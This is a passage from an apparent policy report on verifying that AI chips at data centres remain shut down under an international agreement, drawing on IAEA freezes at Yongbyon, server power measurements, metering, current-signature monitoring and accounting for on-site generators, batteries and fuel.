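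The first freeze followed an agreement with the United States in October 1994. It covered a small working reactor, a fuel factory, a plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel, and two unfinished reactors, one of them at nearby Taechon. IAEA inspectors confirmed within about a month that all five had stopped. According to GAO's *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the inspectors relied mainly on seals, which they checked frequently, and also used video cameras. Where North Korea refused seals, they inspected at 20 minutes' to an hour's notice. They photographed the unfinished reactors at the start and compared those photographs with new ones a few times a year.

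This took few people. The IAEA described a typical mission as two inspectors on site for two weeks, with 15 cameras running around the clock.

The IAEA was confident that the plants were frozen, but maintenance was harder to monitor. North Korea insisted on running some equipment in the plutonium plant briefly each month, to keep it in working order in case the agreement collapsed. Inspectors watched these runs and made surprise visits, but GAO reports that they could not be sure North Korea stayed within the time limit. The IAEA planned to install sensors to detect whenever the equipment ran. An operator of idle chips might well ask for similar test runs. The agreement should fix their length in advance, and a meter should record them from the first day.

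North Korea also refused to let the IAEA install instruments on its tanks of liquid nuclear waste. Seals and cameras could not give enough assurance because inspectors could not reach the pipes connected to the tanks. A data centre would pose the same problem if its power cables ran through ducts that the operator would not open.

North Korea ended the freeze openly. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), it announced on 12 December 2002 that it was lifting the freeze and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. On 21 December, North Korean staff began cutting the seals themselves, starting at the reactor, and by 24 December they had reached the plutonium plant. The last inspectors left on 31 December, 19 days after the announcement.

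The second freeze began in July 2007, after talks between six countries. An IAEA team arrived on 14 July and confirmed the shutdown within days. It applied seals immediately and planned to install surveillance equipment later, according to an agency statement republished by the Acronym Institute (2007). The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007) describes how inspectors identified the essential equipment at each working plant and concentrated their seals, cameras and radiation monitors on it. North Korea agreed to let them visit any part of the fuel and plutonium plants where such devices were impractical. A verifier at a data centre could likewise concentrate on the few switchboards that feed the racks, rather than on thousands of servers.

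This time the inspectors' access was interrupted before it ended. According to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée (RPDC)* (2009), the agency removed its seals from the plutonium plant at North Korea's request in September 2008; in October, North Korea barred the inspectors from all the plants, then readmitted them four days later. The final break came on 14 April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch. The inspectors removed their seals and switched off the cameras the next day, and left on 16 April (IAEA, 2009).

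Both freezes ended because North Korea chose to end them, and each time the IAEA knew at once. The seals and cameras gave other governments prompt and unambiguous warning but no way to keep the plants shut, which is about as much as such measures can achieve. The warning was also more useful than it would be at a data centre, because North Korea expected to need one to two months to restart its reactor, and chips can be restarted much faster.

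### Sites where only some chips must be idle

The Yongbyon freeze covered whole plants, but many data centres run AI chips beside ordinary servers that nobody wants to switch off, such as those of a hospital or a bank. Scher and Thiergart describe a narrower option that suits such sites, which is to unplug only the AI chips. These chips need special racks, cooling and network equipment, so there are many ways to show that they cannot be running. In Scher and Thiergart's simplest example, the operator takes the chips out of the racks and stacks them on a table.

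If other equipment at the site ran a power-hungry non-AI workload, it would make power measurements of the whole site useless. This is another reason for Scher and Thiergart's advice to keep AI and non-AI computing apart. They also advise against placing AI chips at sensitive military sites, where the host state would have good reason to keep inspectors out. Operators can follow this advice when planning a new data centre. At an existing one, moving thousands of servers may be impractical, and separate power feeds are the next best option.

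With a separate feed, one set of distribution boards serves only the idle racks. The operator opens the breakers on those boards and the inspectors seal them open. Many sites have emergency switches that can join the two halves of the electrical system, so the inspectors also have to find these and seal them open. They also need a wall, a cage or at least a camera between the idle and working areas, because an AI server moved a few metres into the working area would have power again. Rewiring a busy building takes time and may interrupt service to other customers, so the operator could unplug the racks first and add the separate feed later.

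Inspectors at such a site should also sample some racks in the working half to confirm that the machines there are ordinary servers.

### What the operator's own telemetry adds

The operator controls the software that collects the chips' telemetry (their own reports of power draw, temperature and workload), so the verifier can use this data mainly for comparison with readings from its own instruments. If the verifier's meter shows a brief rise in current, the logs may show that a technician started one server to replace a part. If the logs show nothing, the inspectors know which racks to visit first.

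Telemetry is most useful for chips that are powered on but idle, where it can help explain changes in power draw. Chips that are off send no telemetry, so the verifier cannot tell whether a chip has no power or someone has only cut its network connection. The location checks that Avellar and Grunewald describe have the same limit, because they estimate where a chip is from how quickly it responds to a signal, and it must be on and connected to respond.

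Better security inside the chips could eventually change this. Baker and colleagues think that built-in features could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error of any method they studied, but they list unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips might need replacing. Scher and Thiergart describe one feature that would suit a shutdown well. New firmware, the basic software stored on a device, could require each chip to hold a licence that expires after a set time or amount of computation. The verifier would keep the chips idle by refusing to renew the licences. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could enforce this against a state trying to get around it, though they think cameras that reveal tampering might make it workable.

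## Measuring the power that enters the site

Seals show whether someone has reopened a breaker, and a meter measures how much electricity then flowed. To interpret the reading, the verifier has to work out what it should be if the operator's declaration is true.

### What a chip and its server draw

The H100's rated maximum is 700 watts. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, found that an H100 drew 71.8 watts when it was switched on but no program was using it. When a program opened a connection to the chip but did no work, the draw rose to 121.7 watts. The connection made the chip raise its clock speed from 345 to 1,980 megahertz and hold it there. Filling up to 64 gigabytes of the chip's memory changed the draw by less than a watt.

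Vadari's readings come to about 10% of the rated maximum with no program open and 17% with one, which is lower than some in the industry assume. *GPU power management is a work in progress* (Smolaks, 2025) reports that experts put the idle draw of Nvidia's chips at 20% of the rated maximum and think that a chip with data in its memory does not idle at all. The experts were right that a loaded chip draws more, but the open program causes the increase, not the stored data.

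The extra power a chip draws while an inactive program is open does not fade with time. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) left a program open but inactive for as long as 34 minutes, and the chip's power and clock speed stayed high throughout. An agreement that allows chips to idle with the power on should therefore require the operator to close every program that uses them.

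The rest of the server often draws more than its idle chips do. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured the power that a server with eight H100s drew at the rack (*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, 2024). It drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle and at most 8.48 kilowatts under a stress test, against a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. By Vadari's figures, eight idle chips account for only about 0.6 of the 1.86 kilowatts. The rest goes to ordinary processors, memory, fans and losses in the power supplies.

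Cooling also affects how much power an idle server draws. *Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compared two eight-H100 servers and found that the liquid-cooled one drew 1.78 kilowatts at idle and the air-cooled one drew 2.17 kilowatts. Part of the difference comes from fans, which count as IT load because they are inside the server.

A server that draws 8.48 kilowatts uses about 1.06 kilowatts per working H100. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 1.3 kilowatts, taken from Nvidia's data sheet, is therefore too high for this purpose. A verifier who used it would conclude that 100 kilowatts could run only 77 chips, when it could run 94.

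Newer chips draw more power. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have rated maximums of 1,000 and 1,100 watts, and both reached at least 95% of their maximum on the heaviest image-recognition task in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026). Idle figures for these chips are harder to find. Lei and colleagues mention that a B200 used 0.00267 kilowatt-hours during 44 seconds of inactivity with a program open, or an average of about 218 watts.

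Measurements of servers that are shut down but still plugged in are even scarcer. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) leaves this state out of its model because operators normally keep AI clusters energised at all times. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough upper limit from Meta, which runs 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at a 150-megawatt site. It budgets 50 watts per server for the small controller that stays on, the start-up drive and other minor parts. A plugged-in server that is off therefore probably draws some tens of watts.

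| State | One H100 | Server with eight H100s | Newer chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakers open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shut down, still plugged in | About 0 | Probably tens of watts | About 0 |
| Powered idle, no program open | 72 W | 1.8–2.2 kW | No firm figure |
| Powered idle, program open | 122 W | About 0.4 kW more | About 218 W (B200) |
| Full load | Up to 700 W | 7.0–8.5 kW | About 970 W (B200) |

The verifier should use published figures only as a starting point. Vadari also collected 18 days of readings from 14 H100s in two servers and found that idle draw differed between the servers by about 23 watts per chip. In a hall with 8,000 H100s, an error of that size per chip would total 184 kilowatts. It would be better to measure a random sample of the operator's own servers in each state before the shutdown begins.

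### The rest of the IT load

Switching off the AI chips does not switch off the network that connects them. Ardestani and colleagues allot 11.1 kilowatts to network switches for every 72 chips at Meta's site. That is 154 watts per chip, more than twice what an idle H100 draws, or almost 13 megawatts for 83,000 chips. Storage and ordinary servers add about 10% of the AI servers' power, or another 12 megawatts. If Meta cut power to the AI servers alone, the site might still draw as much as 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

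The operator has little reason to keep the chips' own network running once the chips are off, so the agreement can require that network to be switched off too. Storage may have to stay on because customers may still need their data.

Ordinary servers that stay on make the expected reading less certain, because their power draw depends on how busy they are. *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026) reports that one Intel server drew 251 watts when idle and up to 460 under stress, while an AMD server drew between 204 and 310. The draw of 1,000 such Intel servers could therefore vary by about 209 kilowatts, enough to run about 25 H100 servers at full load. A separate meter on the ordinary servers would remove this uncertainty, because the verifier could subtract their actual draw.

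### How the house load falls

Estimates of the house load vary widely. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) notes that IT equipment can account for as much as 90% of a site's load, which leaves as little as 10% for everything else. Meta's planners similarly allowed 300 kilowatts on each main switchboard for cooling and other mechanical systems, alongside 2.7 megawatts for IT. Nvidia's example budget for a 100-megawatt site sets aside 20 megawatts for the facility. *Cooling Matters* cites a range of 30% to 50% of total energy for cooling alone in data centres in general. The verifier cannot rely on any of these percentages, because they differ so much and all describe working sites.

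After a shutdown, most of the cooling load gradually disappears because the servers no longer produce heat. The chips cool within minutes, but the water in the pipes and the building itself can take hours. The chillers then run less often or stop. The power used by adjustable-speed pumps and fans falls roughly with the cube of their speed, so a fan at half speed uses about an eighth of the power it uses at full speed.

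Some of the house load remains, such as lights, alarms and cooling for any equipment left on. Transformers and battery systems also lose a little power whenever they are live, even with nothing connected, and air conditioning may have to control humidity to keep the idle equipment from corroding.

The remaining cooling load depends on the weather. Ardestani and colleagues recorded the peak mechanical power on one of Meta's switchboards each day for ten months. It rose in summer and exceeded the planned allowance for short periods. A verifier who set the expected reading in January would therefore raise false alarms in July, while using a July reading all year might lead them to overlook a real load in January.

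A sensible approach is to record the house load at different outdoor temperatures during the first week or two after the shutdown, while inspectors are present to confirm that the chips are off. The verifier can use these readings to predict the house load later. Meters on the chillers and pumps would help, because the verifier could then measure much of the load instead of predicting it.

### Unexplained load

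Once the verifier has an expected reading, the test is a subtraction:

unexplained load = metered power − declared IT load − house load

Here the declared IT load includes any power that the agreement allows the idle chips to draw. If the chips are powered off and their breakers are open, that amount is zero.

In a hall with 1,000 H100 servers (8,000 chips), all with their breakers open, the verifier might expect a house load of 200 kilowatts, give or take 20. A reading of 215 kilowatts would be within that margin, but a reading of 300 would leave 100 kilowatts for the operator to explain.

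One hundred kilowatts would run about 12 of the servers at full load, or 94 H100s. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft treaty's calculation, these chips would need about four months to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors would have time to find a violation of this size.

More servers could be running if each drew less power. In the 2024 test by Latif and colleagues, a server drew 4.68 kilowatts while training a small image model with its chips 36% busy. At that draw, 100 kilowatts could supply 21 servers, though each would do less computing. Zand and colleagues saw the same effect on a B300, which drew 36% of its rated maximum on one task. Inspectors should allow for the larger number of servers when they decide how many racks to visit.

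The test is weaker for chips that are powered on but idle. The same 1,000 servers would draw between 1.78 and 2.17 megawatts while idle, depending on the server model and its cooling. If the verifier knew only this range, the 390-kilowatt uncertainty could hide about 59 servers running at full load instead of idling. If the operator also left programs open on every chip, the expected reading would rise by another 400 kilowatts.

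An unexplained load does not prove a violation, because a contractor may have plugged in heaters or a pump may have failed and left its backup running at high power. Nor does power draw prove that chips are doing useful computing. Ardestani and colleagues describe a program that makes each GB200 draw almost 800 watts on meaningless arithmetic to keep the site's total demand steady during training. The agreement should set a limit on unexplained load in advance and give inspectors the right to visit whenever the site exceeds it.

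### Where to put the meter

The verifier can measure power at five main points between the grid and the chip. The accuracy figures in the following table are typical rather than guaranteed, and apply to equipment near its normal load.

| Place | Accuracy | Readings | Usual controller | What the reading leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility billing meter | 0.2–0.5% | Energy totals every 15 or 30 minutes | Utility | Power made on the site, and where in the site the power goes |
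| Substation feeder | 0.5–1% | Every few seconds | Utility, or the operator if it owns the substation | Power made on the site, and the split between customers on a shared feeder |
| Battery-backup output | 1–2% | Every second or few seconds | Operator | Cooling, and any racks with another supply |
| Rack unit | 1% to several per cent | Every few seconds to once a minute | Operator | Equipment plugged in elsewhere |
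| Chip supply cable | Depends on the probe | Thousands to millions a second | Whoever installs the probe | The rest of the server, and any current that reaches the chip by another path |

The billing meter is already installed and measures all the electricity the site buys. Its infrequent readings matter less for an idle site than for a working one, because the meter adds up energy continuously. A ten-minute burst of computing still appears in the total, although the reading does not show when it happened.

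A meter at the battery-backup output also measures power from generators and batteries, which the billing meter does not. Its reading excludes most of the cooling, so it should be close to zero when all the chips in a hall are switched off. Operators already measure power at such points. Meta's control software records the power through each switchboard and panel every second so it can slow the chips down before a breaker trips.

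Rack readings help to locate a load, but their quality varies. Meta's racks measure power with a small metering circuit inside the power supply. Ardestani and colleagues compared these readings with those from an oscilloscope on the rack's input and from sensors on the panels that feed several racks. The racks' readings were consistently too high, but the researchers found that they could correct the error by using the 70th percentile of each minute's readings.

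A verifier should not apply that correction to idle racks, because Meta derived it from racks running demanding jobs. The panel sensors are a better choice because they were more accurate, and a verifier who finds an unexpected load on one panel has only a few racks to search. Each of Meta's panels can carry up to 197.5 kilowatts, enough for roughly four GB200 racks.

Energy storage inside the rack makes little difference to this test. Nvidia has built storage into the power supplies of its GB300 racks to smooth out spikes in demand, but this storage, like any battery, does not reduce the total energy that passes through the meter.

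For a site whose chips are powered off, the best arrangement is probably a billing-grade meter at the boundary and a second set of meters on the cables or panels that feed the declared racks. The boundary meter covers the whole site, and the rack meters should read zero. The difference between them is a running measurement of the house load.

### Small loads on large meters

Engineers choose a site's meters to be accurate at full load. A site built for 150 megawatts may draw 1 megawatt during a shutdown, and the same meters may measure that small load inaccurately.

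Part of the problem is that manufacturers state a meter's error either as a percentage of the reading or as a percentage of full scale. When a site draws 1 megawatt, an error of 0.5% of the reading is only 5 kilowatts. On a 150-megawatt meter, an error of 0.5% of full scale is 750 kilowatts however little the site draws, which could hide about 700 H100s at full load. Billing meters usually use the first convention, while many panel displays and control-room instruments use the second. The verifier should check which one applies before relying on any reading.

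Even good billing equipment has no guaranteed accuracy at very low currents. A meter cannot carry thousands of amps, so it relies on current transformers, which are rings around the supply cables that produce a small copy of the current. For one common class of billing-grade transformer, the standard allows an error of up to 0.2% between 20% and 120% of the rated current and up to 0.75% at 1%, but sets no limit below that. If a site's transformers are rated for the current it draws at 150 megawatts, a drop to 1 megawatt falls just outside the guaranteed range.

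Power is also harder to measure accurately when the load is light. Transformers and electrical filters draw a current that flows back and forth without using energy. This current is a small share of the total at full load, but it can be most of the total on an idle site. The meter then has to measure a small amount of real power within a larger current, and a slight timing error in the current transformer causes a much larger error in the measured power.

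The remedy costs little compared with the site. The operator can feed the house load through a small temporary supply, with a meter sized for that load, and then open the main breakers for inspectors to seal. If the main supply has to stay live, the verifier can fit a second set of current transformers with a lower rating. These may not withstand the full load, so the operator would have to remove them before restarting, which would give the verifier some warning.

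### Utility records and sealed meters

The utility's records are valuable because the operator does not normally produce them. The utility also has a reason to keep them accurate, since it loses money when a meter reads low. It can compare the total power leaving a substation with the sum of its customers' meters, and an unmetered load of several megawatts would show up as a loss.

Past power records help inspectors check the declaration itself. A thousand working H100 servers should draw around 8 megawatts. If a hall declared to hold that many has never drawn more than 3 megawatts, the operator may have had little work for them, or some of the servers may be dummies. Inspectors should find out which before they accept the count.

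Many people can also see the effect of a large shutdown on the grid. Vercellino and colleagues describe a 2024 incident in Virginia in which a power-line fault caused 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre load to leave the grid within 82 seconds. Grid operators have to respond to a change of that size, so their records would be difficult to alter without anyone noticing. But a drop in grid load does not prove that the computers are off. In Virginia, automatic switches disconnected the data centres to protect their equipment, and computers can keep running on backup power after such a switch.

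Utility data is much weaker evidence if the utility answers to the state under inspection. A government hiding a running site could order a state-owned utility to supply false bills, and it might also control the grid operator. In the United States or Europe, private companies and independent regulators hold many of the records, so falsifying them would take the cooperation of more people, though a government could use secrecy laws to get their help. The verifier should base its conclusion on its own meters and use utility records for comparison.

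In commercial contracts where a lot of money depends on a reading, the buyer and seller often install a main meter and a check meter on the same supply, and follow an agreed procedure if the two differ by more than a set amount. A verifier could use the same arrangement, owning one meter and letting the operator or utility own the other. Each side would then have readings it had reason to trust.

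The verifier has to protect the whole measuring circuit, since tampering with the wires between a current transformer and its meter can make an accurate meter read low. Inspectors should seal the current transformers, the terminals and the meter's cabinet. The meter can sign each reading with a cryptographic key so the verifier can detect any later change, and it should keep its own log in case someone cuts the communication link.

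Inspectors can also test the meter with a known load. Data centres often use load banks, which are large electric heaters, to test their generators. If inspectors switch on a 100-kilowatt load bank downstream of the meter, the reading should rise by 100 kilowatts. They can repeat this on each visit and at unannounced times. The test is especially useful on an idle site, where a broken meter could otherwise be mistaken for a real shutdown.

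### How demand-response programmes measure a reduction

Utilities already pay large customers to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. Semafor's *Data centers’ new strategy to reduce power crunch* (2026) reports that the industry-funded research group EPRI has published a method for applying such programmes to data centres, with support from Nvidia, Meta and two large power companies. Data centres would use less power when demand is high in return for money or a faster grid connection.

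American demand-response programmes commonly measure the reduction in one of two ways. In the first, the utility estimates what the customer would have used on that day, usually from the average of several recent similar days. It may adjust this baseline using readings from the hours just before the event. The reduction is then

reduction = baseline − metered power

If the baseline is 100 megawatts and the site draws 70, the utility credits it with a 30-megawatt reduction. But nobody can measure the baseline directly, because it is the power the site would have drawn without the reduction. A customer that expects an event can also use more power beforehand to make the later reduction look bigger.

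Under the second method, the customer promises to stay below a fixed ceiling, say 40 megawatts, during an event, and the utility checks the meter against it. This is much closer to a verified shutdown, because the parties agree on the ceiling in advance and don't need to estimate what the site would otherwise have used.

These programmes show that data centres can accept a binding limit on their power and that meter readings can show whether they kept to it. But the events usually last only a few hours, and the two sides can normally take a dispute to a regulator or a court. Some programmes also let customers meet their target by starting their own generators, which helps the grid just as much but keeps the computers running. A verifier could use the same kind of fixed limit and dispute rules, but would need to add control of on-site generation.

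### Recognising an idle chip from its current

A different method suits chips that stay powered on. Scher and Thiergart suggested that a verifier could record sensor readings during permitted work and later flag any readings that differ. Kimpson tested this on an Nvidia H200 in a November 2026 study, treating idling as one of the permitted activities.

Kimpson clamped a current probe around the chip's main supply cable and recorded 23.4 hours at about 200,000 samples a second. The recordings covered an idle chip, a small language model answering requests, and the training of that same model, which was sometimes disguised. A program that had learned only from the permitted activities scored each five-second stretch by how much it differed from them. Separate recordings of permitted work set the threshold for a suspicious stretch. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive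 stretches crossed it.

On the test day, the monitor raised one alarm during the 8.35 hours the chips were idle. It also detected all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted requests, typically within three seconds.

A single alarm is not enough to establish a rate, and Kimpson calculates that the true rate could be as high as 0.6 an hour. Even one alarm every 8.35 hours would be a problem on a large site, because 8,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 960 alarms an hour. The verifier could require alarms to last longer or use one probe for several chips, which Kimpson did not test.

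Kimpson's finding that idle current varies from day to day is based on comparing two sets of recordings. The monitor flagged only 0.1% of the idle stretches from the test day but 9% of those recorded a day later to help set the threshold. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of all the stretches in the second set would exceed it, and nearly all of those that did were idle, so the 9% is not an ordinary false-alarm rate. The second set also included only about 14 minutes of idle recording, and Kimpson found that the choice of recordings could shift the threshold considerably.

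Some of that variation may come from the instrument. A recorder that takes 200,000 samples a second can represent fluctuations only up to about 100,000 a second. Faster fluctuations show up as false slower signals unless a filter removes them first, and Kimpson's equipment had no such filter. During training, the false signals accounted for at most 0.32% of the recorded variation, but an idle chip's current is so small that the false signals could be up to 13 times as strong as the genuine one. The program may therefore have learned to identify idle chips by these false signals, and a different recorder could give different results.

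The probe also responds only to changes in current, not its steady level, and the program ignored the size of the signal. Kimpson's monitor therefore recognises the shape of an idle chip's current but doesn't measure how many watts the chip draws. It also misses the current that reaches the chip through its slot on the circuit board. A verifier would need a second, simpler meter to apply the power limits described above.

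The monitor's reliability depends on its reference recordings, which Kimpson tested by deliberately introducing flaws into them. When he left idling out entirely, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. The verifier would at least notice this mistake immediately.

Other mistakes produced no warning signs. In one test, Kimpson left idling out of the recordings that the program learned from but kept it in those that set the threshold. Idling was so unlike the data the program had learned from that its scores pushed the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden bursts and raised no alarm on permitted work.

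A dishonest operator could produce a similar failure by running some training while the verifier made the reference recordings. Adding 18 stretches of training to the 340 reference stretches that set the threshold completely hid the best-disguised training run.

Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and then test the monitor with work it should flag. In the case where the monitor missed every burst, a test with undisguised training would have exposed the fault, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of such training. The same test would not have exposed the 18 added stretches, because the monitor still flagged over 99% of undisguised training. The test work therefore has to resemble the permitted work as closely as disguised training would.

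This problem does not arise at a site where every chip is off, because the expected current is zero and the operator cannot corrupt that reference. For powered-idle chips, the method is promising but unproven. Kimpson tested a single chip, a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and disguises that were not adapted to the monitor. He also did not test a reference made only from idle recordings, which a verifier would use at a site where no work is allowed.

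## Accounting for power made or stored on the site

*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Texas regulators approved an arrangement linking a 1,099-megawatt gas plant to a 760-megawatt data centre in Freestone County. The grid operator subtracts the data centre's consumption from the plant's output and bills the difference. A single meter at the grid connection would show 339 megawatts flowing out to the grid if both ran at full power, but also if the data centre were off and the plant ran at about 31% of its capacity.

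Engineers call generators on the customer's side of the grid meter "behind the meter". A site with enough of these generators can open its main breaker and run without the grid.

### The energy balance

To detect computing that runs on such power, the verifier adds up all the electricity that the site imports, generates or takes from storage, and subtracts what it exports, stores or uses for declared purposes:

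unexplained energy = grid imports + generation + battery discharge − exports − battery charging − declared uses

Imports and exports are the energy entering and leaving the site. The grid meter has to record them separately, because a net figure would bring back the Freestone problem. Generation is the output of every generator, turbine, fuel cell and solar array, each measured on its output cable. Measuring battery charging and discharging requires a two-way meter at the battery's terminals. Declared uses are the house load, any IT load that the agreement permits, and energy lost in transformers and cables. Dividing the result by the length of the period gives the average unexplained load.

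Suppose that in one week an idle site imports 50 megawatt-hours, its generators produce 4 during a test, and its batteries release 0.5 and take in 0.6. It exports nothing, and its declared uses total 47.1. That leaves 6.8 megawatt-hours unexplained, an average of about 40 kilowatts. That much energy would run 38 H100s at full load all week, or about 6,400 for one hour. The weekly total would be the same in both cases, so the verifier would have to look at shorter-interval readings from each meter to tell them apart.

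The method works poorly beside a large power plant. An error of 0.2% on 1,099 megawatts is 2.2 megawatts, enough for about 2,000 H100s. At a site like Freestone, the verifier should instead meter the line from the plant to the data centre. At any site, the balance is mainly useful for catching a supply that the meters on the declared racks miss.

### What can supply the racks

The sizes and running times below come mainly from Holbrook and colleagues, SlashGear's *Why Do Data Centers Use Diesel Generators?* and Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey of American data centres that plan to make their own power.

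| Source | Typical size | How long it can run | Best evidence that it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel backup | 2–3.5 MW per engine | 24–96 hours on stored fuel, longer with deliveries | Run-hour counter, output meter, fuel stock |
| Gas engines | 0.5–20 MW each | Continuously, with pauses for maintenance | Gas meter, run-hour counter, output meter |
| Gas turbines | About 16–400 MW each | Continuously, with pauses for maintenance | Gas meter, emissions monitor, output meter |
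| Fuel cells | Tens of megawatts to over 2 GW per site | Continuously | Gas meter, output meter |
| Solar panels with batteries | Depends on the land available | Daylight, plus a few hours | Output meter, weather records |
| Battery backup | Up to the full IT load | About 30 seconds to 80 minutes | Two-way meter, state of charge |
| Private line from a nearby plant | Hundreds of megawatts | As long as the plant runs | Meter and sealed switch on the line |

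Operators install more diesel backup than they need. SlashGear describes a site in Loudoun County, Virginia, with 245 generators that can produce 715 megawatts, about twice the site's expected grid draw. An inspector therefore cannot assume that the backup plant is too small to run the chips. Backup generators can also cover long outages. After a substation failed in June 2025, 62 generators ran for a week at Microsoft's data centre in Leesburg, Virginia.

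Gas turbines and engines can supply all of a site's power without the grid. Large turbines are poorly suited to small loads because their low-emission burners work properly only above about half of the rated power, or 35% with upgrades. A 35-megawatt turbine would therefore be a poor way to supply a few hundred chips. Small engines are better suited to that, so inspectors should check them with particular care. Meta plans to supply a data centre in El Paso with 813 gas generators of 450 kilowatts, each of which could run about 420 H100s.

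The inventory of generators also needs regular checks, since some generators arrive on trailers. Thomas reports that GE Vernova says it can install its 35-megawatt mobile turbine in 14 days. Some suppliers deliver compressed gas by truck, so a site without a pipeline may still have gas.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, so they emit far less nitrogen oxide than turbines. This makes emissions records less useful to the verifier, but the cells still need a steady supply of gas. They run at several hundred degrees and take hours to warm up, so an operator may ask to keep them hot during a short shutdown. The agreement should either forbid this or set an allowance for the gas it uses. Bloom Energy makes nearly all the fuel cells on order for data centres and does most of the installation and maintenance itself, so inspectors could compare its service records with the operator's.

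Solar panels use no fuel, but they are hard to hide. Averaged over day and night, they produce perhaps a fifth of their rated output, and each megawatt of panels takes up about two hectares, so an average supply of 130 megawatts would need some 1,300 hectares. Inspectors can use local weather records to estimate what the panels should have produced and compare the estimate with the meter reading. Inspectors will find gas plants more often than solar panels, and S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) concludes that an efficient gas plant outperforms solar panels with batteries for supplying a data center.

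Backup batteries only have to supply power until the generators start, so they hold little energy. At Microsoft's data centres they need to last about 30 seconds, which at 130 megawatts is only 1.1 megawatt-hours. But operators are adding much larger batteries to smooth the swings in power that AI training causes. Meta's site in Bowling Green, Ohio, is due to have 176 battery containers that can together deliver 339 megawatts for two hours, or 678 megawatt-hours.

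A battery of that size needs its own entry in the accounts, because it may be full when the shutdown begins. By the figures used earlier for the H100, a training run that reaches the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations takes about 294 megawatt-hours:

10²⁴ operations ÷ 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip × 1.06 kW per chip ≈ 294 MWh

The Bowling Green batteries could supply twice that without importing any power. Inspectors should therefore record how much energy each battery holds on the first day, have the operator discharge it to the lowest level safe for its cells, and seal its breaker open if the site can do without the battery.

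A private line can bring power from a plant outside the fence. The chips of xAI's Colossus 2 are in Memphis, Tennessee, but its turbines are nearby in Southaven, Mississippi. An inspector who checked only the Memphis property, or only Tennessee's permits, would miss the turbines. The verifier has to include such a plant in the site's energy balance or measure the power it sends through the private line with a meter the verifier trusts. If the plant also sells power to others, its fuel records are little help in working out how much power the site received.

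### How much fuel hidden computing would burn

A litre of diesel holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a large generator turns roughly 37% of that into electricity. Each kilowatt-hour therefore takes about 0.27 litres:

litres per hour = power in kilowatts × 0.27

The generators would burn about 35,000 litres an hour to supply the 130 megawatts that Scher and Thiergart estimate 100,000 H100s need. A road tanker carries around 30,000 litres, so the site would need about 28 deliveries a day. SlashGear reports that larger sites store more than a million US gallons (3.8 million litres), which would last about four and a half days. Neighbours would hear the engines, and anyone watching the gate could count the tankers.

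But if half of one per cent of that load, 0.65 megawatts, ran in secret, it would burn about 175 litres of fuel an hour, or 4,200 litres a day. A full tank of 3.8 million litres would last almost two and a half years without a delivery. That load would still power about 610 H100s, which would reach 10²⁴ operations in 19 days at the speed assumed in the draft treaty's calculation.

| | 130 MW | 0.65 MW |
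|---|---|---|
| H100s at full load | 100,000, with a margin | About 610 |
| Diesel per hour | 35,000 litres | 175 litres |
| Tanker deliveries | 28 a day | 1 a week |
| Time to empty a 3.8-million-litre store | 4.5 days | About 2.5 years |

The run would use about 80,000 litres of diesel, and the total would be about the same however many chips shared the work. That is less than three tanker loads, or about 2% of the full store, so inspectors relying on fuel stocks alone would have to measure the tanks to well within 2% to detect it. Daily readings would not be enough, because diesel expands as it warms, and a rise of 1.5 degrees would add about as much volume as the hidden engine burned in a day. Readings corrected for temperature and compared over several weeks would reveal much more.

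Gas is easier to account for, since most sites store little or none of it. Holbrook and colleagues report that a contract for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day can run about 750 megawatts of engines. At that rate, 130 megawatts would take 26 million cubic feet a day and 0.65 megawatts would take 130,000. Even the smaller flow would be obvious on a pipeline meter that should read zero. But it would not be noticeable at a plant that legitimately runs for the grid, such as Freestone, where 0.65 megawatts is less than a thousandth of the output.

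### Checking that a generator stayed off

Run-hour counters are most useful for detecting a small load that runs for a long time, where fuel records are weakest. Most generators have a counter that records how long the engine has run, whatever its load. Running one engine continuously for 90 days would add 2,160 hours, while testing it for an hour each week would add about 13. Inspectors should read every counter rather than a sample, because the extra hours could be spread across the site. Amazon's data centre in Manassas, Virginia, has 93 diesel generators. If the same 2,160 hours were split evenly among them, each would gain only about 23, but the total for all 93 would still be far above the 1,200 or so that weekly tests would produce.

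The operator owns the engine's running-hours counter and could disconnect or replace it. Inspectors should photograph the counter on the first day, seal its housing and compare its reading with maintenance records, since manufacturers schedule service by running hours. A Caterpillar gas engine, for example, may need its first major overhaul after about 20,000 hours. Inspectors should look more closely at any engine whose parts are more worn than expected for the hours on its counter.

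The verifier should also fit a meter to each generator's output, or to the switchboard where several generators join. The meter directly measures the generation term in the energy balance. It also records the engine's load during each hour recorded on its run-hour counter, which matters when the operator says the engine was running for a test.

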